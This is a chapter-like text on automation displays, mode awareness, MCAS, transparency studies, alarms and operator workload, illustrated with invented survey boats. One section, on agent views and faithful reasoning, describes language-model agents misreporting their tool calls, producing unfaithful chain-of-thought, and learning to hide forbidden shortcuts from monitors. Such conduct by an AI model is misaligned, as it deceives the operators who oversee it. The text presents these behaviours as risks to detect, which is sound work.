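The first question is about a mode of the automatic throttle. Below 64 knots, the throttle pushes the levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back, while above that speed the levers stay where the pilot puts them. Three of the sixteen pilots remembered the need to disconnect the throttle only when the researchers asked about it directly, so they had the knowledge but didn't apply it. One of the four who answered correctly thought disconnecting it was just standard procedure and did not know why it mattered.

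During the final approach, the researchers also switched off the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Its pointer vanished from the pilots' main display, and some pilots took several minutes to notice even though they were looking straight at it. Nobody measured the delays precisely, but it seems right that a display should clearly mark missing information instead of leaving a blank space. If one of the boats loses its camera picture, the display should show a crossed-out frame and the message "no picture since 10:31".

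The good results on routine tasks could easily have given the airline false reassurance. Christoffersen and Woods argue that many such systems perform adequately only because resourceful people make up for machines that display too little information, and this effort is hard to see until a situation exceeds it. The experiment reveals gaps in what the pilots knew and noticed, but it can't show how much a better display would have helped, because they all used the same cockpit displays. It is also limited because the pilots described some of their actions instead of carrying them out.

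Sarter and Woods think that designers should first reduce the number of modes, though airlines with different needs press manufacturers to add more. For modes that have to stay, they suggest announcing mode changes through sound or touch, because pilots' eyes are already busy, and adding a display of what the automation has done and will do. The part showing future actions is only a forecast, and in the bay it would be wrong as soon as a ferry appeared.

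They are less keen on having the computer block wrong actions, since it would have to identify what the pilot was trying to do. They also doubt that every crew member should have to agree to each input, because checking would use up the effort the automation was supposed to save. The psychologist Earl Wiener used to say that pilots on automated flight decks most often ask what the machine is doing, why it is doing that and what it will do next. Sarter and Woods add a fourth question: "how in the world did we get into that mode?" Designers can answer it by displaying what triggered the mode next to the mode itself.

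### Checking a display on paper

Designers can find some mode problems before anyone builds a display. In *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000) treat the correctness of a display as a mathematical question of whether it provides the information about the machine that the operator's task requires. In a simple version of their check, the designer lists the machine's states and what each event does in each state, then groups the states that look the same on the display. The designer then looks for an event that can have different results within one group, where the operator has to know which result will follow.

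The screen that shows each survey boat as a green dot labelled AUTO is a good test. This table covers three states and three events.

| State | Label | Operator sends a new route | Boat detects a vessel | Operator sends "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following its line | AUTO | Follows the new route | Gives way | Stops |
| Avoiding traffic | AUTO | Drops the new route and later returns to the old line | Gives way | Stops |
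| Stopped | STOP | Stores the route for the restart | Stays stopped | Stays stopped |

The first two states share a label, so they form one group. Detecting a vessel has the same result in both, as does the stop command, but the boat accepts a new route while following its line and silently drops it while avoiding traffic. The display is inadequate for this task because an operator who sends a route sees AUTO before and after in either case. The operator can't tell whether the boat accepted the route, and may find out only when it turns up on the wrong line twenty minutes later.

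The same rule in symbols is useful for larger machines. Let *d*(*s*) be the label that the display shows in state *s*, and let *r*(*s*, *e*) be the result of event *e* in that state, as far as it matters to the operator. The display fails if there are two states *s* and *t* and an event *e* such that

*d*(*s*) = *d*(*t*) but *r*(*s*, *e*) ≠ *r*(*t*, *e*).

Separate labels, such as LINE for the first state and AVOID for the second, solve the problem because each state then forms its own group, and no event has two different results within a group. The operator also has to learn that AVOID means "wait before sending a route", so the training manual has to include this distinction too. The company could instead change the boat so that it stores a new route while avoiding traffic and follows it afterwards. AUTO would then pass the check, and the company would have one fewer difference between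 modes to explain.

Heymann and Degani's *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces* proposes a formal procedure for generating an interface and its manual from a description of the machine. The interface should be correct and as simple as possible. Suppose a boat's software has separate states for avoiding traffic to port and to starboard, and every command works the same way in both. If the operator only needs to give commands, both states can share the label AVOID. But if the operator also has to account for a sandbank to port, the states need separate labels so that the operator can tell which one the boat is in.

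Even with separate labels, a route can be lost because of radio delay. The link takes five seconds, so the operator may see LINE and send a route just as the boat detects a yacht and starts to turn. The boat then drops the route, although the operator did everything right. If each boat turns aside once every ten minutes on average, and the operator sends thirty routes in a shift, this happens about 30 × 5/600 = 0.25 times per shift, or once every four shifts. To find this problem on paper, the designer would have to include the delay in the table as a state for "route sent but not yet received". To solve it, the boat could send back a receipt, such as "route 15 accepted" or "route 15 rejected, avoiding traffic". As with the valve light, the operator needs to see what the boat did with the command, not just that it was sent.

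### What the check can't establish

A display can pass the check and still fail in use. The 737-300 shows one label while the automatic throttle controls the levers and another once the pilot can move them freely. The two modes look different, yet only five of the twenty pilots expected both labels and only four would have disconnected the throttle. The check assumes that operators look at the display, know what each label means and remember it under pressure, so tests with people are needed to find out whether they do.

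Boat 3 also has separate labels, since its display changes from LINE to AUTO when it turns aside. It passes the check for new routes but still runs aground, because its operator can't tell glare from a yacht in time. A designer could reveal this problem by treating "avoiding a real vessel" and "avoiding glare" as two states that the operator must tell apart, but only if someone had already thought of glare.

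*Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2013) describes formal verification as a way to prove that a suitably scaled model of a system does or doesn't have some desirable property. The proof covers only the model, which leaves out whatever the modelers forgot or considered unimportant. Scale matters because each added function multiplies the number of states. A boat with six functions, each with four modes, has 4⁶ = 4,096 combined states and more than eight million pairs of states to compare for each event. A computer can easily search that many, and when it finds a failure, it can list the steps that lead there. A large plant has far more states, so the designers have to simplify the model and may remove the detail that causes a problem.

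The boat's camera software learned from examples, and it uses a large network of numbers to turn a picture into a detection. Nobody can list all the states of such software in a useful table. But designers usually place it inside ordinary program code that decides when the boat turns, stops or accepts a route, and they can check that code. The table above treats "boat detects a vessel" as an event that may occur at any moment, whether or not a vessel is there, so the check shows that the labels are adequate for any sequence of true and false detections. The company still has to measure how often the detections are false. The check also doesn't help with a machine in which a learned program makes the decisions directly, without fixed rules around it.

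### The control function that 737 MAX crews didn't know about

The first crews of the Boeing 737 MAX did not know about its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), whereas the operators at Three Mile Island at least knew that their plant had a relief valve. MCAS was flight control software that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor on the nose indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply into the oncoming air. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight that crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

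The FAA, the US aviation regulator, lists three safety issues with MCAS in its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*: it relied on a single sensor, could repeat its command after resetting, and could move the stabiliser too far. The crews therefore had to recognise what was happening and intervene, but they lacked two pieces of information.

The first thing pilots didn't know was that MCAS existed. According to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed "culture of concealment" in 737 MAX design, report says*, a congressional investigation found that Boeing asked the FAA in 2016 for permission to remove references to MCAS from the crew manual, and got it. In its preliminary findings, the House Transportation Committee (2020), which ran the investigation, had accused Boeing of hiding the function from pilots. Boeing disclosed MCAS after the Lion Air crash, so pilots' ignorance of it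 explains that accident better than the later Ethiopian Airlines one.

The crews also lacked a warning that the aircraft's two sensors disagreed, which happens only when one is faulty. The FAA had certified this alert as a standard feature, but Boeing had tied it to an optional indicator, so it didn't work on about 80 per cent of the fleet. Fierce Electronics reports that Boeing planned to wait three years, until 2020, to correct this with a software update, and did not acknowledge the fault until after the Lion Air crash.

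It is unclear how much the alert would have helped. A message that two sensors disagree identifies the faulty input but not what the aircraft is doing because of it. Pilots who had heard of MCAS might have connected the message to the nose repeatedly dropping, but others would have had little reason to. The crew could see that the stabiliser was moving, because two large wheels in the cockpit turn with it, but not what was moving it or that it would move again.

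The check for labels gives the same diagnosis. When a pilot raises the nose by adjusting the stabiliser, the adjustment normally holds, but if a false reading has triggered MCAS, the software soon pushes the nose down again. The same pilot action can have two different results, and the cockpit had no label to distinguish them. A designer could have discovered this on paper, but only if the model included a false reading from a single sensor.

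Boeing also had evidence that recognising the problem took time. Business Jet Traveler reports that a company test pilot needed more than ten seconds in a simulator to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS command, while federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The House Transportation Committee found that a response slower than ten seconds risked catastrophe. One test pilot's simulator session can't establish how long crews usually need, but it should have prompted Boeing to measure response times with ordinary crews, who have less practice with failures.

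Before the aircraft could return to service, the FAA required new display software, new and revised crew procedures, and a test of the angle sensors on every aircraft. It evaluated the procedures in September 2020 with other regulators, including those of Brazil and Canada. All three safety issues concern MCAS itself, so a better display alone would not have made the aircraft safe.

### A live view of a software agent

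Operators have the same questions about a software agent's state, mode and intention, although it has no rudder or valve to measure. Suppose the survey company asks an agent to clean the soundings from its boats, draw a chart and email it to the harbour office. The agent does this through tool calls, which are requests to other programs such as a mail server. This example and its messages are invented, like the boats. A live view of the agent's work could contain these entries.

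| What to show | Poor entry | Better entry |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and progress | "Working…" | "Step 3 of 5, 410 of 600 files cleaned. Step added at 13:52: repair damaged files" |
| Tool call and its result | "Chart sent" | "Mail server accepted the message at 14:02. No receipt from the harbour office" |
| Permissions in force and who set them | "Agent on" | "May edit charts. Must ask before sending. Set by the operator at 13:40" |
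| Next action | None | "Next: delete temporary files" |
| Nearness to a limit | "Budget exceeded" | "$46 of $50 spent, about 8 minutes left" |

Entries about tool calls should come from the program that carries them out, not from the agent's own account. An agent built on a language model can write "chart sent" when it has only prepared the message, or when the mail server has rejected it. An operator who relies on that report is in the same position as the crew who relied on the valve light.

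An agent may rewrite its plan while it works, so "step 3 of 5" can become "step 3 of 9" without any loss of progress. If the view shows only the latest plan, the operator can't tell that the job has grown. A better view marks each new step and shows when the agent added it.

An agent's permission settings are the part of it that most resembles a cockpit mode. Suppose that in one setting the reply "go ahead" approves a single action, and in another it approves everything until the end of the job. If both settings look the same on the screen, the operator can't tell which approval the reply will give, and the display fails Degani and Heymann's check. A designer can check these settings in an afternoon because the program that enforces them has only a handful, even though nobody can list the states of the language model itself.

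An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in an hour, and a list of them all would be no better than the printout from the radio telescope. The designer could group the calls under the steps of the plan and put those that change something outside the agent's own workspace at the top. Sending an email or deleting the original soundings matters more to the operator than reading a file. This ordering is especially important at L5 on Feng's scale, where the user has little information besides the logs.

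Showing the next action helps only if the operator sees it before the action happens. Suppose a display announces every deletion sixty seconds in advance, but the operator is busy with other work and glances at it once every five minutes. Four out of five wrong deletions would then go ahead before the operator saw the announcement. The system should therefore wait for approval before taking any action that can't be undone.

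## Explaining the machine's reasons, limits and uncertainty

An operator who has to approve a deletion or decide whether to stop a turn needs to judge whether the machine has a good reason for the action. The operator of boat 1 could do this within ten seconds because the screen showed why the boat was turning. But reasons take time to read, and a convincing one may lead an operator to accept a bad turn. Researchers study these effects in experiments on transparency. Here, transparency means the amount and kind of information an interface gives about a machine's aims, reasons and expected results.

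### What to explain

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory divided this information into three levels, which match the three parts of situation awareness. Level 1 covers the machine's aims and current actions. Level 2 adds its reasons, and Level 3 adds the projected results and their uncertainty. The model guided eight of the seventeen experiments that van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir reviewed in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022).

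Suppose boat 3 again mistakes glare for a yacht and turns towards the uncharted sandbank. Its screen could show these invented messages.

| Level | Message | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1: aims | "Turning 20° to port to keep clear of a vessel" | The turn is deliberate |
| 2: reasons | "Vessel on camera, 300 m ahead. No radar contact" | The detection is doubtful, because radar would probably show a yacht at that distance |
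| 3: projected results and uncertainty | "Back on line in 3 minutes. Least depth on the way 6 m. 6 in 10 camera-only detections are real" | Where the boat will go, and how often such detections are right |

The Level 1 message would be the same for a real yacht. At Level 2, the missing radar contact gives the operator a reason to look at the camera picture. Level 3 adds useful information but also a mistake, since the depth comes from the same chart that leaves out the sandbank, and a projection can't reveal errors in the data it uses.

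None of these messages would help with floating nets, because a boat that cannot detect a net has no reason or uncertainty to report. Operators have to learn about such limits in training or from a standing notice, such as "Boats cannot detect nets. Check the camera near the fishing grounds."

### What 131 students did with an aid's reasons

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports an experiment in which 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles on each of 200 missions. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it, and on conditions such as rain along the route. The importance of each factor changed from mission to mission. A decision aid recommended one vehicle, and the student had 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or pick the other vehicle. The aid was right 75 per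 cent of the time.

On half the missions, the display showed only how much weight the aid gave each factor. On the other half, it also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each factor, which conditions the aid had included, and how many points it had added or subtracted for them. Whenever the aid was wrong, it had missed a condition or miscalculated its effect, so an attentive student could find the missing symbol or the wrong number. Some correct recommendations contained harmless errors of the same kind, so students couldn't simply reject the advice whenever they found one.

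The table's last column gives the effect size as partial eta squared, where 0.01 counts as small, 0.06 as medium and 0.14 as large.

| Outcome | Less transparency | More transparency | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% | 0.34 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% | No significant effect |
| Sensitivity, *d*′ | 1.81 | 2.15 | 0.16 |
| Bias (more negative means readier to agree) | −0.25 | −0.39 | 0.18 |
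| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s | 0.09 |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 0.07 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.05 |
| Usability, from 0 to 100 | 58 | 61 | 0.05 |

Tatasciore and colleagues write that transparency affected every outcome. However, the students did not reject more of the wrong advice than before, even though the display now contained the evidence against it. They also became more willing to agree, which isn't an improvement in itself.

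Sensitivity measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, and it can rise even if they catch no more errors. Let *H* be the share of correct advice they accept and *F* the share of wrong advice they accept. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and bias = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. With less transparency, *H* is 0.86 and *F* is 0.28, so *d*′ = 1.08 + 0.58 = 1.66. With more, *H* is 0.91 and *F* is 0.27, so *d*′ = 1.34 + 0.61 = 1.95. Almost all of the gain comes from *H*. (The values in the table are higher because they average the students' individual scores.)

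At these rates, the students would choose correctly in 82.5 of every 100 missions with less transparency and 86.5 with more. In practice missions without the aid, they chose correctly about 83 per cent of the time. The aid saved them a couple of seconds per mission but did little for their accuracy unless the display showed the aid's reasons. This comparison probably overstates the aid's benefit, because the students had less experience during practice.

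In the earlier calculation for the boats, errors occurred when the operator missed a failure or overruled a correct recommendation. The extra information reduced only the overruling, from 14 to 9 per cent of correct recommendations. It would have given almost no benefit to a company concerned mainly with missed failures.

### Why confidence estimates helped so little

In the same experiment, 67 of the students also saw each recommendation labelled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They knew that these meant 90 and 60 per cent confidence, and the labels were accurate. The labels had no overall effect on any outcome.

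The confidence labels did change how readily the students agreed with the advice, however, but not how well they could tell right advice from wrong. The students rejected 74 per cent of the wrong advice labelled "somewhat confident" and 64 per cent of the wrong advice labelled "highly confident". They also rejected 13 per cent of the correct advice labelled "somewhat confident", compared with 9 per cent of the correct advice labelled "highly confident".

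Labels like these are of little use to someone who can't check the advice. With only two options, such a person should accept any advice that is more likely right than wrong, whether it is right 90 or 60 per cent of the time. Someone who can check could still use the labels to decide when checking is worth the effort. If the students had accepted all "highly confident" advice unchecked, they would have been right on 45 missions out of 50, compared with about 44 when they checked. On 50 "somewhat confident" missions, they would have been right on 30 by accepting all the advice, compared with about 41 when they checked. The students had no other use for the effort they could have saved by not checking "highly confident" advice, but an operator with four boats might.

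An older study of pilots flying in icing conditions had a better result. As Tatasciore and colleagues describe it, pilots who saw the aid's current confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice. The aid was right 89 per cent of the time when its confidence was high but only 25 per cent when it was low, so it made sense to do the opposite of low-confidence advice. Some pilots did this every time, so they also rejected such advice when it was correct.

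Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested showing an aid's confidence as a percentage instead of a label. Fifty-six students steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions while the aid recommended a direction, and half of them also saw its confidence. Those who saw it followed 75 per cent of the recommendations to turn, compared with 72 per cent in the other group. The groups did not differ significantly in this, in safety or in trust.

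This was a weak test of confidence estimates. The displayed values ranged only from 65 to 80 per cent, while the aid was right about 59 per cent of the time on hard problems and always right on easy ones. Students in general also followed the advice less often on hard problems (64 per cent, against 81 on easy ones), so they may already have noticed the difference in reliability that the percentages were meant to show. With so few people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

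For the boats, telling operators that "6 in 10 camera-only detections are real" is useful if they would act differently on "9 in 10". The company could train them to check the camera picture in the first case and to attend to another boat in the second. It would also have to measure these rates in its own bay, since low sun and wet lenses may change them.

### Explaining the aid beforehand

Pharmer and colleagues had more success in their other experiment, with an explanation that took up no space on the screen. They told 72 students in advance that the aid took account of safety, delay and the rules the students had learned, which favour turning right to pass behind the other ship. The aid's advice was correct in 28 of the 32 encounters that required a turn.

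In an earlier study, students using an aid that ignored the rules followed only 48 per cent of correct recommendations to turn left. In this study, students followed 61 per cent, presumably because they knew that the aid had taken the rule into account and still recommended breaking it. But the aid itself had also changed, and there was no group without the explanation, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from explaining. The paper is also inconsistent about safety, since in one place it reports larger distances between the ships than in the earlier study and in another it reports no difference.

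Explaining neural nets to operators beforehand takes little effort, and there are few other ways to inform them. This evidence makes it reasonable for a company to do so, but the company shouldn't expect the same gain.

### Following advice more often is not enough

Pharmer and colleagues count a compliance rate closer to the aid's reliability as better calibrated. This is too weak a test. Suppose an aid is right 87.5 per cent of the time and someone follows a random 87.5 per cent of its advice. With two options, that person chooses correctly in

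0.875² + 0.125² ≈ 0.78

of cases, or 78 per cent, which is worse than always accepting. Calibrated reliance means accepting the machine's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so one needs both rates to judge it.

The students who received the explanation followed 72 per cent of the correct recommendations to turn and 68 per cent of the wrong ones, so they hardly distinguished between the two. In the earlier study, students followed 85 per cent of the wrong ones. That drop may be more valuable than the rise in compliance, although it is based on four wrong recommendations per student.

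Compliance can mislead a buyer, as another invented example shows. The boats make 100 turns, 90 correct and 10 wrong, and the company tries two displays.

| | Plain display | Persuasive display |
|---|---|---|
| Right turns the operator allows | 85 of 90 | 89 of 90 |
| Wrong turns the operator stops | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| All turns the operator allows | 88 | 96 |
| Correct decisions | 92 | 92 |

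Operators comply more often with the persuasive display and make the same number of correct decisions, but they let through seven wrong turns instead of three. The persuasive display is therefore worse, despite its 96 per cent operator acceptance, because a wrong turn may lead to the loss of a boat, while stopping a good turn only causes a delay of a few minutes.

### Letting operators ask for reasons

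Operators might read reasons more carefully if they had asked for them. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested this with the vehicle task and an aid that was right 80 per cent of the time. They ran two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, who could choose more or less transparency each time in one set of missions.

Students chose to see more information on 39 per cent of missions in one experiment and 43 per cent in the other. Twelve students in the first experiment and twenty-one in the second never asked for more. In the first experiment, students rated the missions for which they wanted more information as harder, at 5.5 on a ten-point scale against 3.9 for the rest. A larger financial penalty for mistakes made no significant difference to their choice. Being able to choose did not make decisions more accurate than a fixed display did,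 and it raised workload in the first experiment.

A boat designer who hides the reason behind a "Why?" button should therefore expect some operators never to press it. The students' behaviour also suggests that people press such a button when a problem looks hard, so operators may not press it when glare looks like a yacht, because the situation seems straightforward.

Surprisingly, the fixed display with more transparency did not significantly improve overall sensitivity in either experiment. In the second experiment, it did help students who saw it in the last block (*d* = 0.60, a medium effect), but not those who saw it in the first block. People may need practice before they can use the extra information.

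Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled six of their group's experiments with this task. With more transparency, participants on average accepted correct advice more often, showed greater sensitivity, decided faster and had a lower workload. They were also more biased towards agreeing, and they did not get better at rejecting wrong advice. The pattern from 2024 is therefore probably real for this task, but all six experiments come from the same research programme, so they do little to show whether it holds elsewhere.

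### Navigators and nuclear crews

Professionals know their work well enough to question a machine's reasons. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, reports a trial in which 34 ship navigators interpreted displays from a system that avoids collisions and groundings by itself. They saw sixteen traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The displays had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

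More transparency improved navigators' situation awareness without adding to their workload. It also helped them understand the system's reasoning as well in heavy traffic as in light traffic. But they took longer to grasp the system's decisions and plans when the display showed its reasoning. The trial measured understanding, so it doesn't show whether the navigators would have stopped a wrong turn in time.

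When the operator has only thirty-five seconds to spare before the sandbank, reasons that take five seconds to read are worth including if they save a sixty-second search through a log. They do harm if the operator already knows enough to act. A designer could put the planned action first, in large type, with the reasons underneath, so that the operator can stop reading early.

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports two experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear plant. The displays showed the activity of small automatic functions, such as controllers and protections for individual components, next to the components concerned. In one experiment, spoken messages also described this activity. The crews found the work less complex, responded faster to upsets and detected more deviations. They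 also rated their situation awareness higher when the spoken messages stated both what had failed and why than when the messages left out the cause.

In the third experiment, an automatic agent ran a start-up procedure for the whole plant. Separate displays showed its current step, next actions, alerts and history, which covered most of what a supervisor might ask. The displays did not improve situation awareness, workload or goal achievement, and the crews detected fewer plant deviations and checked less information. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews had trouble watching the agent and the plant at once, and that the displays drew attention away from the plant.

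Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the principle to agents. The third experiment changed both the kind of automation and the placement of the information, so it is unclear which change caused the poor result. Until someone tests them separately, a sensible precaution is to show each reason beside the boat on the chart, where the operator is already looking for ferries.

### Why the reviews disagree

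van de Merwe and colleagues selected their seventeen experiments from 1,714 search results and sorted them by the person's job. Transparency tended to help people who responded to proposals and people who supervised a machine and could intervene, mostly without adding workload. For people who only watched, the results were unclear. The review did not pool effect sizes, because many of the papers reported too few statistics.

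Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) pooled results in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* and found that transparency made people more accurate and faster. The size of the benefit is less certain. Pharmer and colleagues, who include one of the meta-analysis's co-authors, describe the gain in accuracy as large in one passage and as small to medium in another.

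Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. She also ran an experiment in which 24 people used a machine-learning aid to plan maintenance, and found no evidence that showing a rationale improved their reliance on the aid. An experiment that small could detect only a large effect.

Failing to find an average benefit doesn't show that there is none. Suppose, as an invented example, that five studies show a benefit of 0.6 standard deviations and five show a loss of 0.2. The average is +0.2, but because the studies differ so much, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to +0.5. A reviewer couldn't rule out an average benefit of zero, even though half of the displays worked well. It would help a designer to know what those displays had in common.

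Researchers use "transparency" to mean different things. One team adds bar graphs of an aid's calculation, another adds a percentage, and a third adds a whole screen about an agent. An average of their results is hard to apply to any one display.

They also differ in their participants and tasks. Twelve of the seventeen experiments in the systematic review used people who were not experts in the work. Students have no experience to compare with the machine's reasons, though they also have no old habits to unlearn. In many of the favourable experiments, a person checked one recommendation before anything happened. The nuclear crews in the third experiment had to follow an agent that was already acting, while also monitoring the plant as usual.

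Whether the machine was ever wrong matters most for interpreting the results. If the machine is always right, anything that makes people agree with it more will improve their score, even a false explanation. Only an experiment that includes wrong advice can show whether people judged better or were just more willing to agree.

In their systematic review, van de Merwe and colleagues found no study in which decisions became less accurate with more transparency. But Tatasciore and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others in which people given more transparency accepted more wrong advice and became worse at telling it from right advice. The review also cites that experiment, and if it was one of the seventeen studies reviewed, the two accounts conflict.

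The evidence suggests that showing how an aid reached a recommendation can help people accept good recommendations once they have practised with the display. There is little evidence that showing the machine's reasons alone helps operators catch more of its mistakes.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The student experiments depended on the display accurately showing what the aid had missed. If the aid had missed the rain, the graph had no rain symbol. If the graph had shown the symbol anyway, even the most careful student would have found nothing wrong.

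An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually determined the decision. A boat's message can be faithful if the program that starts the turn copies the detection that triggered it onto the screen, even though the message doesn't explain why the camera software mistook glare for a yacht. If the supplier then adds a language model to write friendlier messages, the model might use the boat's track and the chart to write "Turning to avoid a yacht and stay in deep water". That reason sounds better but is less accurate, because depth had nothing to do with the turn.

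The same problem is more acute in software agents built on language models, because many of them write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and operators can mistake this text for a full record of the decision. The model generates this reasoning the same way it generates any other text, and it may omit factors that influenced the result.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful without understanding the model's internal workings. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint influenced it, and faithful reasoning would include the hint. Work published in 2025 found that models often switched answers without including the hint in their reasoning. Researchers can also shorten or alter the written steps and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably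 didn't depend on those steps.

Written reasoning is still worth reading because it can reveal a bad plan before the agent acts. It is likely to be more informative when a task is too hard to do without intermediate steps, since models seem to rely on it more in such cases. But if developers penalise a model for writing about a forbidden shortcut, the model may learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 therefore treats written reasoning as useful evidence that may not last, rather than as proof of what a model is doing.

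For an operator, a suspicious passage in an agent's reasoning is stronger evidence than a clean one. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent does something improper in 5 of 100 jobs, its reasoning reveals this in 3 of the 5, and 2 of the 95 proper jobs also look suspicious. Of the 5 jobs with suspicious reasoning, 3 are improper, so the operator should stop and check. Of the 95 with clean reasoning, 2 are improper, so the risk has fallen from 5 per cent to about 2. If the reasoning revealed only 1 of the 5 improper jobs, the risk after clean reasoning would still be about 4 per cent, and the operator would have little reason to feel reassured.

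The operator can learn more by comparing the agent's explanation with something the agent didn't write. If the agent that prepares the survey chart writes "removed 40 soundings because they were noise", the operator can open the original soundings. The log of tool calls shows which files the agent read, but not which of them influenced it. A statement of confidence such as "I am 90 per cent sure" is also generated text, and the company can trust it only after counting how often such statements turn out to be right.

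A buyer can ask the supplier to test faithfulness by removing the stated cause. For the boats, an invented draft requirement might read: "When the supplier removes the displayed cause from the recorded sensor data and replays the encounter, the boat shall continue on its line in at least 95 of 100 replays." If the display gives a yacht as the reason for a turn and the boat still turns after the supplier deletes the yacht, something else caused the turn. The recordings must contain only one reason to turn, because a boat with both a yacht and a ferry ahead would rightly still turn for the ferry after the yacht was deleted. With an agent built on a language model, the supplier would also have to run each replay several times, because the model may act differently on the same input.

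## Keeping alarms, workload and handover of control usable

Operators need time to read a machine's reasons, answer alarms, help other machines and take over the controls. An operator on a six-hour shift must fit all of this into those hours and can attend closely to only one thing at a time. Designers can therefore treat usability as a time budget. The total work that a system creates has to fit into the shift, and each task has to be finished before the hazard it addresses does harm. A system can easily meet the first condition and fail the second. For example, an operator may have a free hour after lunch but be too busy at eleven to keep a boat off a sandbank.

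### How many alarms are real

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms, because safe moments far outnumber dangerous ones. Let *p* be the share of time intervals that contain a hazard, *h* the share of those hazards that the detector catches, and *f* the share of safe intervals in which it raises an alarm anyway. Real alarms then occur in *hp* of all intervals and false ones in *f*(1 − *p*), so the share of alarms that are real is

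*hp*/(*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If a hazard is present in 1 per cent of intervals, and an alarm detects 95 per cent of hazards but also sounds in 5 per cent of intervals without one, then 0.0095/(0.0095 + 0.0495), or 16 per cent, of alarms are real. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.5 per cent raises that share to 66 per cent.

The table applies these rates to one shift in the invented bay. Four boats running for six hours make 1,440 boat-minutes, about 14 of which contain a hazard. The operator spends 40 seconds on each alarm.

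| | First detector | Better detector | First detector, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Hazards detected | 95% | 95% | 76% |
| False alarms per shift | 71 | 7 | 7 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 16% | 66% | 61% |
| Hazards missed per shift | 0.7 | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| Time spent on alarms | 57 minutes | 14 minutes | 12 minutes |

A supplier can achieve the figures in the middle column only by improving the detector, for example by combining the camera with the radar. The last column shows the result if the supplier just makes the old detector less sensitive. Its ability to tell hazards from safe moments, the *d*′ used in the student experiments, stays at about 3.3, so it gives fewer false alarms but misses more hazards.

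A detector that misses more hazards may still be the better choice, because people respond to alarms less often when few of them are real. In an experiment James Bliss and colleagues published in 1995, students heard alarms of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were real. About nine in ten students roughly matched their response rate to the share of real alarms. If the boats' operator did the same, they would respond to only 0.95 × 0.16, or 15 per cent, of hazards with the first detector, but 0.76 × 0.61, or 46 per cent, with the less sensitive version.

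Professionals don't always behave like this. In 2009, Wickens and other colleagues examined nearly 500 conflict alerts at American air traffic control centres. Almost half were false, but controllers at the centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore an alert. The controllers could see the aircraft on their radar screens and had often dealt with a conflict before the alert came. A false alarm does less damage if the operator can check it at a glance, so the company should place the camera and radar pictures next to the alarm. It should also measure how its own operators respond to alarms, because the students' figures came from a task where ignoring an alarm put nobody at risk.

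The formula also counts each alarm separately, although one fault can set off hundreds. At the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in the last eleven minutes before an explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if every alarm was correct, nobody could have read them all. Designers can reduce such floods by grouping alarms by probable cause. If fog blinds the cameras on all four boats, the operator needs one message about fog rather than four about cameras and a dozen about the functions that depend on them.

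### How many machines one person can supervise

Researchers who study robots estimate this number with a formula for fan-out, the number of machines that one operator can keep working. Neglect time is how long a machine works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it going again. While one machine runs alone, the operator can serve others, so

fan-out = neglect time/interaction time + 1.

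If a survey boat runs for 120 seconds and then needs 40 seconds of attention (invented numbers again), the operator can manage 120/40 + 1 = 4 boats. Machines may also stand idle until the operator gets to them, which adds to the interaction time. With 20 seconds of waiting per interaction, the fan-out drops to 120/(40 + 20) + 1 = 3.

The simple formula assumes that all machines are alike and independent, that the operator switches between them instantly, and that their requests arrive in perfect rotation. With four boats, the operator has no spare time, since four 40-second interactions fill the whole 160-second cycle. But real requests bunch together. If both times vary randomly around the same averages, following exponential distributions, queueing theory gives the following results.

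| Boats | Average wait before the operator responds | Share of the operator's time that is free |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 seconds | 53% |
| 3 | 24 seconds | 35% |
| 4 | 42 seconds | 21% |

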